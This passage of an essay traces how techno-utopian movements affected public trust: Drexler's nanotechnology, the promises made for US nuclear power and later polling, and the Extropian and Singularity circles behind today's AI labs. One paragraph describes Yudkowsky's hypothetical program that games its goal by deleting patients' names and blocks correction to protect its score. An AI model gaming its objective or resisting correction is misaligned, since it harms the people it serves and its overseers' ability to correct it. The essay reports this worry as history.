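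Protein design, the first step of Drexler's 1981 plan, has since advanced rapidly. For decades scientists found it very hard to design a protein that would fold into the shape they wanted. AI programs that predict a protein's shape, such as AlphaFold, and newer ones that generate designs have removed much of the difficulty. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechologies*, Drexler argues that they have reopened the path he described, after forty years of disappointing progress.

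Drexler's accurate predictions are weak evidence that he influenced protein design. Biologists wanted new proteins for medicine and industry whether or not anyone built an assembler. The first chapter of *Engines of Creation* opens with a quotation from Kevin Ulmer, research director of the biotechnology company Genex, who called protein engineering a first major step towards structuring matter "atom by atom". Ulmer shared some of Drexler's hopes, but his company also had commercial reasons to engineer proteins. The movement therefore probably had little influence on protein design, the part of Drexler's plan that has worked best.

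The later steps are still missing. Most designed proteins work in water, as Smalley thought such chemistry must, and they do not yet assemble diamond or steel. Drexler accepts that a long series of developments remains, including several more generations of materials and devices. He expects AI to determine how quickly these come, and now thinks advanced nanotechnology matters less than AI.

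## Effects on public trust: the promises made for atomic power

Richard Smalley accused Drexler's circle of scaring children, but nobody had measured public opinion well enough to check. Atomic power allows a better test of how grand promises affect public trust. Its promoters predicted almost free electricity and an end to famine, and pollsters have asked Americans about it since 1945. Critics of technological hype often say that such broken promises destroy trust, and some say they destroy it permanently.

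Atomic power is a borderline case of a techno-utopian movement because most of the vision came from the US government. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the wartime bomb project in 1947. It had laboratories, a large budget and control of the nation's uranium. Others helped its officials spread the vision. William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter who had written press releases for the bomb project, described an age of plenty. Physicists such as Edward Teller proposed new uses for nuclear explosions, and companies formed a trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, in 1953. Most of these people were doing their jobs, and they had no shared club like the L5 Society. The public may also judge an official's broken promise more harshly than an enthusiast's, so the results may not apply to private movements.

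### Three kinds of trust

To trust a technology is to believe that it will work safely and usefully if competent people run it. To trust its promoters is to believe that the people who build, sell or praise it are honest about it. To trust its regulator is to believe that the officials who oversee it would find a danger and act on it, even against the promoters' interests.

People can have one kind of trust without the others. An airline passenger may think aeroplanes are safe, disbelieve everything the airline says about delays, and rely on government inspectors to ground a faulty plane. Someone else may accept that a reactor could be safe but expect the company to cut corners and the inspectors to ignore it.

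Support for building a technology is also different from trust in it. Someone who fully trusts nuclear power might oppose a new plant because gas is cheaper, and someone with little trust in it might accept one for fear of blackouts. The longest-running polls on nuclear power measured support, so they are only indirect evidence about trust.

### "Too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, made the most famous promise in a speech to science writers in September 1954. He said it was not too much to expect that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted that people would know of great famines only from history books, travel fast and safely under the seas, and live far longer.

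Free fuel would not have made electricity free. Suppose a household paid $10 a month, $2 for fuel and $8 for power stations, wires and staff. If the fuel cost nothing, the bill would still be $8. The president of a Cleveland electricity company called Strauss's phrase "a myth" for this reason, according to *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Thomas Wellock. The trade magazine *Electrical World* complained that the "delusion" would make it harder to explain bills to customers.

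Strauss did not name the source of this electricity, and his defenders have argued that he meant fusion, which joins light atoms, rather than fission, which splits heavy ones and powers every commercial reactor. The Atomic Industrial Forum made this argument in 1980, citing his son and former AEC staff. The AEC had a secret fusion programme that Strauss supported but could not mention. If the argument is right, the record of fission plants does not show that his promise was broken.

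Wellock disagrees. He found nothing about fusion in Strauss's papers on the speech, and the staff's suggestions for the speech concerned fission reactors and related programmes. A few days later, radio interviewers asked Strauss about his prediction and about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. Strauss answered that the day might be close and that he hoped to live to see it. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect. This evidence is fairly convincing. But Wellock also concludes that Strauss spoke only for himself, since he had told the audience that a serious government body should not make predictions and that he would make some "as a person".

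James Ramey, a former AEC commissioner, recalled that nobody took the statement very seriously. That was probably true within the industry, but newspaper readers may have been more impressed, because Laurence repeated the phrase in articles and a book.

### Atoms for Peace and Project Plowshare

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, and the United States helped dozens of countries obtain research reactors. The speech also gave the American government something hopeful to say about the atom while it rapidly built more nuclear weapons.

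The AEC's most extravagant plan was Project Plowshare, which began in 1957. Teller and his colleagues at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California wanted to use nuclear explosions for large construction projects, including a harbour in Alaska and a new canal through Central America. In a July 1962 test in Nevada, a buried bomb several times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima threw out about 12 million tons of earth. It left a crater roughly 100 metres deep and 390 metres across and spread radioactive dust over several states.

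Inuit villagers and some of the AEC's own biologists opposed the Alaskan harbour, and the agency shelved it in 1962. Plowshare then turned to breaking up underground rock to release natural gas. Three tests between 1967 and 1973 released some gas, but it was slightly radioactive and nobody sold it. In 1974 voters in Colorado, the site of two of the tests, amended the state constitution to require a referendum before any further nuclear explosion. The federal government closed the programme in 1977. Most Americans still wanted more nuclear power stations at the time, so they evidently did not judge all uses of atomic energy alike.

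### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 wrote this vision into American law and let private companies own reactors. It made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for encouraging the new industry as well as for licensing the reactors and protecting the public from them. An official who found a fault in a reactor design would therefore be delaying a programme that his own agency was trying to speed up.

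Companies also worried about the cost of an accident. Insurers would cover only about $60 million for each plant, and in 1957 an AEC study estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage to property. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act. The government added $500 million to the private insurance and capped the industry's total liability at the sum of the two:

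**$60 million + $500 million = $560 million, or 8 per cent of $7 billion**

Critics asked why an industry that called its reactors safe needed such a law. The law's defenders replied that insurers had no accident record to base premiums on, and that without the act victims might have only a bankrupt company to sue. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, and Congress later raised it to about $10 billion.

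The AEC's double role came under attack in the early 1970s. A federal court ruled in 1971 that the agency had not properly applied a new environmental law to reactor licences. At hearings that began in 1972, some government reactor scientists said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as the AEC assumed. Congress divided the agency in 1974. From January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected reactors, and a separate agency, later part of the Department of Energy, paid for research.

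### What Americans told pollsters

Pollsters have asked Americans whether the country should build more nuclear plants and whether they would accept one nearby. The answers differ, so a fall in support on one question doesn't establish a fall on the other. The table uses polls reported by Gallup, in Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, and in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, which draws on the Roper Center's archive.

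| Date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Will nuclear power benefit mankind? | 20% almost sure of great benefits; 56% thought it could help if used wisely; 14% doubted or denied that it would be |
| 1964 | Will its development prove a benefit or a curse? | 45% benefit; 28% curse |
| 1976 | Build more plants? | 48% in favour; 31% opposed |
| June 1976 | A plant in your area? | 45% against; 42% not against |
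| October 1978 | Build more plants? | About two to one in favour |
| October 1978 | A plant in your community? | 56% opposed; 35% in favour |
| April 1979 | A plant in your area? | 60% against; 33% not against |
| January 1980 | Build more plants? | Supporters ahead by 12 percentage points |
| 1986 | Build more plants? | 62% opposed, the first majority |
| June 1986 | A plant in your area? | 73% against; 23% not against |

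The wording changed between polls, so small differences in the results mean little. In 1964 some people may also have been thinking of bombs when they answered a question about "nuclear power".

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down without killing anyone. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe.

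### Broken promises and rising costs

Strauss's broken promise does not appear to have destroyed public trust in nuclear power. By the mid-1970s, many of the children he had spoken of were adults paying for their own electricity, but Resources reports that a Harris poll still found three supporters of nuclear power for every opponent.

The 1957 poll suggests that the disappointment was so mild because most Americans had not believed the grandest promises. Only one in five was almost sure that nuclear power would bring great benefits, and most people attached a condition.

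Construction costs explain the industry's decline better than they explain public opinion. Reactors that American companies began building between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times the first estimates. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity also grew more slowly than the companies had expected. They stopped ordering reactors after 1978 and later cancelled every one they had ordered from 1974 onward. In October 1978 the public still favoured more plants by two to one, so lost trust cannot have been the main reason orders stopped.

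In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, the sociologist Rosa makes a broader case against the promoters, blaming past accidents, a growing mistrust of institutions, and the industry's misrepresentations about safety, cheap electricity and waste. Of the industry's promises, the one about safety is the most plausible cause of lost trust because, unlike the promise of abundance, it concerned people's own lives and a single accident could break it. But such assurances were not especially utopian, since a chemical company or an airline would have given similar ones.

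### Accidents, weapons and the regulator

In the Harris series, supporters of more nuclear plants led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident at Three Mile Island and by 1 point soon afterwards. The lead recovered to 19 points by August 1979, fell again when a presidential commission reported on the accident in October, and stood at 12 in January 1980, about half its level before the accident. After Chernobyl, a majority opposed new plants, and Rosa shows that the opposition lasted. In March 1999, 60 per cent of Americans still opposed building more plants and 26 per cent were in favour.

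But accidents do not explain why a majority already opposed local plants by October 1978. Earlier Harris polls had found the opposite. Between those polls, opponents had gained a great deal of publicity from a fire at a plant in Alabama, the public resignation of three General Electric engineers and a mass occupation of a building site in New Hampshire. Polls cannot show which of these events, if any, affected opinion. When pollsters asked about local plants again just after Three Mile Island, opposition had barely changed since October.

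The polls after the accident also show that Americans trusted the technology, the company and the regulator to different degrees. Trust in the technology barely changed, with 64 per cent calling nuclear plants very or somewhat safe in October 1978 and 67 per cent the week after the accident. Majorities consistently accused Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, of concealing the danger. Opinion on the regulator was divided, with 44 per cent rating the NRC's performance positively and 41 per cent negatively. *Nuclear reactions*, an article written in the wake of the accident, describes public trust in the industry as at an all-time low and argues that this distrust acted as a counterweight to companies that wanted looser regulation.

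Nuclear weapons probably influenced opinion earlier. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, environmentalists in the 1960s first objected to the hot water that reactors released into streams, and fear of radiation from weapons tests later led to questions about reactor waste. But people had associated atoms with bombs since 1945, so that association alone cannot explain a change in the late 1970s.

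Scholars disagree about how to detect such an association. William Gamson and Andre Modigliani found that the mushroom cloud seldom appeared in media coverage of nuclear power during a ten-year period that included Three Mile Island. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) calls that observation misleading, because the image circulates throughout popular culture and people can make the connection without anyone mentioning it. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, since an unspoken connection may not show up in newspapers or polls.

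The rise in opposition to nuclear power is hard to explain by the AEC's conflict of interest, because it came after Congress separated the promoters from the regulators in 1974. Gallup found that the share of Americans who wanted to cut back nuclear operations until stricter regulations were in place rose from 40 per cent in 1976 to 66 per cent in April 1979, then fell to 55 per cent in 1980. The reform may have come too late to repair the agency's reputation, or the hearings that led to it may have made people more worried.

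Still, regulation mattered a great deal to the public. Resources compares twelve questions, asked after the accident, that linked new plants to a statement about safety. Opposition varied by 40 percentage points depending on how much assurance the question gave. Between 67 and 75 per cent approved of a temporary halt until the safety questions had been answered, but only 21 to 26 per cent objected to new licences if the government insisted on better standards. Many people would apparently accept nuclear power if they believed somebody competent was checking it.

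The timing therefore fits accidents best, although local opposition had already risen for reasons nobody has fully explained. Distrust of the operators and doubts about the regulator probably made the accidents more damaging. The promise of nearly free electricity may have given critics a useful phrase, but there is little sign in the polls that it changed many minds. The promise could have had an indirect effect if optimism led officials to license much larger reactors before they had enough experience with small ones.

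### France kept its promise and support still fell

France is a useful comparison because its nuclear programme did much of what the government had said it would. After the oil crisis of 1973, the government ordered dozens of reactors to reduce the country's dependence on imported oil. Nuclear Engineering International attributes the public's acceptance to this aim, to confidence in science and state institutions, and to national pride in French engineering. According to a popular slogan, France had no oil but had ideas. By 1989 nuclear power supplied 75 per cent of the country's electricity.

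In a SOFRES poll that October, reported in the IAEA Bulletin (1990), only 14 per cent of the French wanted the country to keep building nuclear plants. Another 67 per cent wanted to keep the existing plants but build no more, and 15 per cent wanted to close them all. So support for expansion can be very low even where a government has kept its main promise. But France had more generating capacity than it needed by then, and some of the 67 per cent may have thought it had enough reactors.

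The French experience also weakens the argument that the regulator's conflict of interest damaged public trust. For decades the safety inspectors worked under the industry ministry, and much of their expertise came from the agency that developed the reactors. France did not create a legally independent nuclear safety authority until 2006. Yet few French people in the 1980s wanted to close the plants.

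The French may have accepted nuclear power partly because it was built so quickly. *Nuclear weather in France*, from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to Germany's Green party, quotes the historian Sezin Topçu's view that planners in the 1970s built as fast as they could to make the choice irreversible. People who depend on reactors for three-quarters of their electricity may want to keep them without trusting the people who built them.

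The French reaction to the March 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan, shows that nuclear accidents do not always have the same effect on public opinion. *A Campaign Effect* (Brouard, Gougou and colleagues, 2013) describes a decline in French opposition to nuclear power in 2011 and 2012 and connects it with the presidential election campaign. Party loyalty apparently influenced French opinion more than the distant accident did.

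### South Korea and "atoms for development"

Jasanoff and Kim developed their idea of the sociotechnical imaginary, a shared vision backed by institutions, by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control and needed containment. South Korea's government promised "atoms for development", in which reactors would help turn a poor country into an industrial one. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these visions led the two countries to respond very differently to Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the anti-nuclear movement.

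Lee notes in *Atomic Dissociation in South Korea* that the country kept building reactors after both accidents and had begun exporting them by 2009. One interpretation is that each government had taught its public how to judge nuclear power. Americans had been taught to judge it by containment, so they could hold Three Mile Island, a failure of containment, against their government. South Koreans could judge the programme by economic growth, which was spectacular. On this view, an ambitious promise can protect a technology as long as people think the promise is coming true.

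South Korea's political system offers a simpler explanation. Military-backed governments ruled the country until 1987, and opponents of official projects risked arrest. In 1975 the government capped liability for a nuclear accident at about $6.2 million, roughly a ninetieth of the American figure, and few people could object. *The contested politics of the Asian atom* (Park and Sovacool, 2023) examines how nuclear facilities in South Korea and Japan end up in remote and economically marginal communities, which have less power to refuse them.

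Events after 1987 support this explanation. In 1988 members of the newly powerful National Assembly questioned the safety of two planned reactors, and the government brought in international experts to calm the public. Protests on Anmyeon Island in 1990 stopped a nuclear waste site, and two years later a ministry set up a foundation to improve public opinion. The government eventually offered $300 million, plus an annual fee, to a region that would take the waste. Much of the earlier quiet probably came from fear or lack of information. The vision may still have helped keep the programme going, but comparing a democracy with a dictatorship cannot isolate its effect.

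### Support returns

In the United States, support for nuclear power has recovered unevenly. Since 1994 Gallup has asked whether people favour using nuclear energy as one source of the country's electricity, which is easier to agree with than building more plants. According to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*, support was 57 per cent in 1994 and reached 62 per cent in 2010. In 2016, when gas was cheap, a majority opposed it for the only time in the series. By March 2025 support had recovered to 61 per cent.

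Other polls show the same trend. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) found that the share of Americans who favour more plants had risen from 43 to 59 per cent in five years. *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) reports a record 77 per cent in favour. Bisconti is a pollster with long ties to the industry, and her figures include no category for people without an opinion, so the level may be too high. In France, 50 per cent of people agreed in 2022 with continuing to build nuclear plants, compared with an average of 24 per cent since 1977, according to L'Echo du Mardi's *Les Français plus que jamais favorables à l'énergie nucléaire* (2023).

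Part of the new demand comes from data centres for artificial intelligence. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have backed a large expansion of nuclear power. The owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, which closed in 2019, plans to restart it, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity. The data centres may be harder to place than the reactors, since Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose having a data centre nearby.

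American support rose while the industry was breaking another promise about cost. Two new reactors in Georgia, finished in 2023 and 2024, were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. The overruns evidently did not stop support from recovering. When Pew asked opponents of nuclear power for their main reason, 44 per cent gave safety, and the next most common answers were environmental harm and waste.

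The recovery is strong evidence against the claim that a technology can never regain public support. It is weaker evidence of renewed trust, because support also rises when people worry about energy. Bisconti found that 44 per cent of those who called energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Some of the recovery may therefore disappear if electricity becomes cheap.

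The people answering polls have also changed. Somebody who was thirty at the time of Three Mile Island was seventy-seven in 2026, and most of today's adults were children or not yet born. The public as a whole could therefore regain trust even if the people who lost it never did. The evidence on age is mixed. Gallup (2026) found that in March 2026, 59 per cent of Americans aged fifty-five and over opposed a nuclear plant in their area, compared with 47 per cent of those under thirty-five. But Pew found that among Republicans, the oldest were the most in favour of building more plants. A proper test would have to follow the same people for decades.

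Local attitudes have recovered less than general support. Local opposition fell from 63 per cent in 2001 to 53 per cent in 2026, still above the 45 per cent of 1976, although fewer people now say they have no opinion.

Surveys in France suggest that people can come to support a technology again without trusting the companies that run it. *Baromètre 2025 La perception des risques par les Français* (Lutun, 2025) reports that in late 2024 only 9 per cent of the French named nuclear risks among their two greatest worries. Yet 83 per cent said that operators must protect nuclear sites against every risk, even very improbable ones, according to the country's nuclear safety authority (ASNR, 2025). Asked who should monitor the effects of a hazardous site on its neighbours, 36 per cent chose a committee of scientific experts, 30 per cent the public authorities, and 8 per cent the operator.

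## The utopian movements behind today's AI companies and AI safety

Atomic power's promoters mostly worked for the government, but the promise of machines that think better than people began with university scientists. People on a few internet mailing lists took it up in the 1990s. Some of the later founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had read, met or taken money from members of those circles. These links are fairly easy to document because much of the lists' correspondence survives. Their effect is harder to show, since the technique behind today's AI came largely from researchers outside the movement.

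### The first promises

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he expected that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

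*Artificial Intelligence*, Kelly's dissertation on Simon, Minsky and their colleague John McCarthy, shows that the three men habitually made such claims. They thought the public misunderstood their work and responded by speculating about its effects on the economy, medicine and much else. Kelly also explains why their promises were hard to disprove. Programs that people hailed in one decade as the first step towards AI became ordinary software in the next, so "real" AI always remained in the future.

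AI research lost funding when its results disappointed, notably in Britain after a critical government report in 1973. But Simon, Minsky and McCarthy had university posts and research grants, so they did not need a movement to support their work.

### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957. An organised movement formed in the late 1980s, when Max More and another graduate student in Los Angeles started a magazine called *Extropy*, named for the opposite of entropy, or disorder. Their followers, the Extropians, wanted much longer lives, space settlement, superhuman machines and very little government. In a newsletter from Jason Crawford's Roots of Progress institute, More recalls that the Extropy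 Institute started with no money, and that Silicon Valley later "gave millions" to organisations that grew out of the movement. He also credits several Extropians with creating Bitcoin, but nobody can confirm this while its inventor stays anonymous.

The Extropians' mailing list shared members with the cypherpunks and with Eric Drexler's nanotechnology circle. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the *singularity* on the list with Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had popularised the term. Vinge expected machines to surpass human intelligence and then design still better machines, after which nobody could predict what would happen. In 1993 he had predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years.

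Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught nineteen-year-old who took part in the debate, wanted less talk and more work. In April 1999 he started a separate list for "Singularitarians", who hoped to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. His announcement, *LIST* (1999), barred discussion of "whether a future is desirable in principle" and referred anyone who wanted it to the Extropians. He planned to vet new members closely, but to relax the standard of dedication for "any random millionaire" who might be interested. That September, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians how their institute and Drexler's had found their first members and money.

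In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set 2010 as the target for a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than people and repeatedly redesign itself. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he wanted a superintelligence in place before anyone could use nanotechnology in a war. The plan called for rich supporters in Silicon Valley and no interference from politicians. He thought supporters should be prepared to oppose or evade regulation of AI, and he considered moving the project to Australia or even China.

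In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original mission, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Over the next three years Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

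Yudkowsky worried about how programs would pursue their goals. Designers give a program a measure of success, which theorists call a utility function, and the program searches for the actions that score highest. If a hospital asked a program to shorten its waiting list, the program could schedule more operations or delete the names of the sickest patients. Both would score well unless the designers had ruled out the second. The hospital would notice and restore the names. But Yudkowsky feared that a program far more intelligent than its designers would find shortcuts they had never imagined, and would stop them from correcting it because a correction would lower its score.

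The institute changed its mission gradually. In 2007 it added the aim of building a research community, and in 2010 it gave priority to theory and mentioned humanity's survival. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned to mathematical research, though it still planned to build a superintelligence itself if necessary. Yudkowsky later lost hope that anyone would solve the problem in time. In a 2025 book, he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the book in The Argument, says that many of Yudkowsky's friends, and surprisingly many of his enemies, say he inspired them.

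### How the companies began

The Singularity Institute found wealthy donors. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005–06. The institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, began in 2006 and had about 1,000 attendees by 2011. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) described the organisation as a "networking center for scientists, entrepreneurs, and investors".

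In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a London neuroscientist and former games designer, came to the Summit to look for money for DeepMind, the company he was starting with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything a human brain can. All three had some connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to Thiel, as Metz, Weise and colleagues recount in *Ego, fear and money* (2023). Hassabis had been one of the world's best junior chess players and knew that Thiel loved the game, so he talked about chess first and saved his business plan for the next day. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million.

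Legg had already explained why he would not wait for Yudkowsky's theory. In a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that making AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving friendliness first was unlikely to win. Yudkowsky replied that he saw basic problems that looked like "automatic killers", and that other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding them. The two men expected much the same future but disagreed about what to do first. AI companies and their most alarmed critics still differ in roughly the same way.

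Elon Musk invested in DeepMind after Hassabis told him that a hostile superintelligence could follow his colonists to Mars. Google bought the company in 2014 for about $650 million and accepted two conditions, a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Musk did not trust Google's chief executive, Larry Page, who thought people would merge with machines and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans. In 2015 Musk and the investor Sam Altman founded OpenAI as a non-profit rival.

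Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on large language models, came to think a deal with Microsoft had made the organisation too commercial. He and about fifteen others started Anthropic in 2021. Amodei had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the most effective ways to do good. In 2011 he had listened in on a call in which Holden Karnofsky, a charity evaluator, questioned the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn about the Singularity Institute, which Tallinn helped fund. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021.

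Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, oversimplifies by describing OpenAI's founders as rationalists, as Yudkowsky's followers call themselves, and longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, came from an academic laboratory in Toronto, and Greg Brockman came from a payments company. But Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who thinks OpenAI could end the world, but his claim about DeepMind agrees with the other accounts.

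### Effective accelerationism

A rival branch appeared on Twitter in 2022. Its members called it effective accelerationism, or e/acc, to mock effective altruism. Its best-known advocate was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and who wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. He argued that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy, that markets and machines together form such a system, and that people should help it grow instead of trying to control it. Accelerationists opposed regulation and wanted AI to spread as widely as possible.

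Marc Andreessen published the movement's most famous text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in October 2023. It is about 5,200 words long and uses "We believe" 113 times. Andreessen argues that growth is essential to a good society and that technology is the only dependable source of it, since population growth is slowing and natural resources are limited. He also argues that markets find the best uses for technology, because no planner could gather all the knowledge that buyers and sellers have. He says AI could help cure diseases and prevent accidents, so people will die if it is delayed, and he calls such deaths a form of murder. His list of enemies includes sustainability, tech ethics and the idea of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar permanent disaster).

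The step about delay is the weakest in Andreessen's argument. If a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year, then a year of testing means 10,000 deaths the drug would have prevented, but regulators test drugs because an untested one may kill more people than it saves. The same comparison applies to AI, and Andreessen mostly leaves out the deaths that untested AI could cause.

Accelerationists are in some ways closer to the original Extropians than safety researchers are, because they kept the Extropians' distrust of government and faith in markets. *AI and the Myth of the Machine* (McGlynn, 2026) argues that "doomers" and "boomers" want the same promised land and differ mainly in how confident they are of reaching it. That is true of many of them, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent will support very different laws from someone who puts it at 90 per cent.

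### People, money and research

Members of these circles gained important positions in AI companies and the US government. Hassabis ran DeepMind until August 2026, when Google announced that he would hand over day-to-day control, and Amodei still runs Anthropic. In 2024 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long written for Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, became head of safety at the US government's new AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen's firm, became a White House adviser on AI.

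Board seats proved less useful. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors, two of whom had ties to effective altruism, fired Altman because they no longer trusted him. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pushed for his return, and he was back within five days. As with the Saint-Simonians, the directors' power depended on other people's willingness to accept their decisions.

The movement's money mattered most when AGI and its safety had little other funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety research. Farrell cites a study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who found that effective altruists had built up that field around *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

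Nearly every chatbot now uses one result of this research. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to teach a program a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict those choices, and the robot practises whatever the second program rates highly. After about 900 choices, the robot could do a backflip. Christiano wanted the method for safety, but OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT polite and helpful, which made the product much easier to sell. Other researchers had already trained programs on human judgments, so some version of the method would probably have appeared anyway.

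Company safety policies also came from these circles. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to strengthen its safeguards as its models reached set levels of dangerous ability, an approach it had developed with a testing group that Christiano founded. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within about eight months. The companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them. In 2025 Google abandoned its broader public pledge not to build AI for weapons. DeepMind's founders had sought legal independence within Google but failed to win it.

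### Laws they supported and fought

The branches clashed in 2024 over a California bill, SB 1047, sponsored by a group linked to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The bill would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and face lawsuits over certain disasters. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and cost when small ones might be just as dangerous.

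A year later Newsom signed a weaker law, endorsed by Anthropic, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The safety movement probably deserves much of the credit, because few other groups were asking for rules about catastrophic risk. Its opponents can claim credit for what the law left out, especially liability. Andreessen's side has since tried to get Congress to override state AI laws, so far without success.

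Some of these ideas also reached foreign policy. Farrell reports from private conversations that prominent Biden officials expected AI to begin improving itself soon, and that this expectation was the main reason the United States cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. His account is plausible, but the officials also had ordinary military reasons to restrict the chips, and private conversations are hard to check.

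The movement's effect on public trust is even harder to establish. In a 2023 Ipsos poll, 83 per cent of Americans did not trust AI companies to develop the technology responsibly. Warnings of extinction may have contributed to this distrust, but so may films, fear of unemployment and years of social media scandals.

### What would differ without them?

Deep learning trains networks of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, by adjusting the strengths of their connections until the output improves. Its central ideas are older than the movement. The journalist Robert Wright (2026) recalls interviewing Geoffrey Hinton about such networks for an article that appeared in early 1984, several years before *Extropy*. In 2012 Hinton and two students, one of them Sutskever, trained a network that recognised objects in photographs far better than rival programs. After Baidu, a Chinese internet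 company, offered them $12 million, Hinton held an auction. The bidders did not need a movement to persuade them that the work was valuable. DeepMind dropped out early, and Google won with $44 million.

Yudkowsky wrote in his 2000 plan that a seed AI would need a great deal of brilliant original design, and was "not a matter of a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". Large language models, the approach that worked, are much closer to the idea he rejected. He correctly expected AI to be especially useful for writing and correcting programs, but the companies achieved this with a different approach from the one he planned.

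AI about as capable as today's would very probably have arrived without the Extropians and their successors, though it is less certain when. In 2010 DeepMind had no serious investor besides Thiel. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, said at a Council on Foreign Relations book launch that nobody else was "crazy enough" to back the company, because its first product was clearly more than ten years away. Without Thiel, DeepMind might have started years later or not at all. But Hassabis had been determined to build AI since his teens, and Google had its own deep-learning team from 2011.

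The movement may have mattered more to the decision to build very large models. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, several of whom later founded Anthropic, reported that a language model's prediction error fell steadily as they spent more computing power on training. The error was roughly proportional to the computing power raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much computing therefore multiplied the error by:

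**10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89**

An 11 per cent improvement for ten times the cost looks like a poor bargain to an ordinary business, but a better one to people who expect further scaling to lead eventually to a machine that can do all human work. OpenAI kept scaling up its models, producing GPT-3 and then ChatGPT. But researchers at Baidu had published similar scaling curves in 2017, and Google had invented the kind of network OpenAI used and built its own chatbots, which it hesitated to release. Without people who expected such a machine, chatbots like ChatGPT would probably have reached the public a year or several years later, and from Google.

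Their influence on safety research was larger. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, before Yudkowsky, that people must be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want, though few computer scientists worked on the problem before 2010. Without the movement, companies would still have tried to stop their chatbots from insulting customers or giving wrong answers. But they would probably have had smaller teams studying whether a model might deceive its makers, and no published thresholds for dangerous abilities when ChatGPT made AI a mass product.

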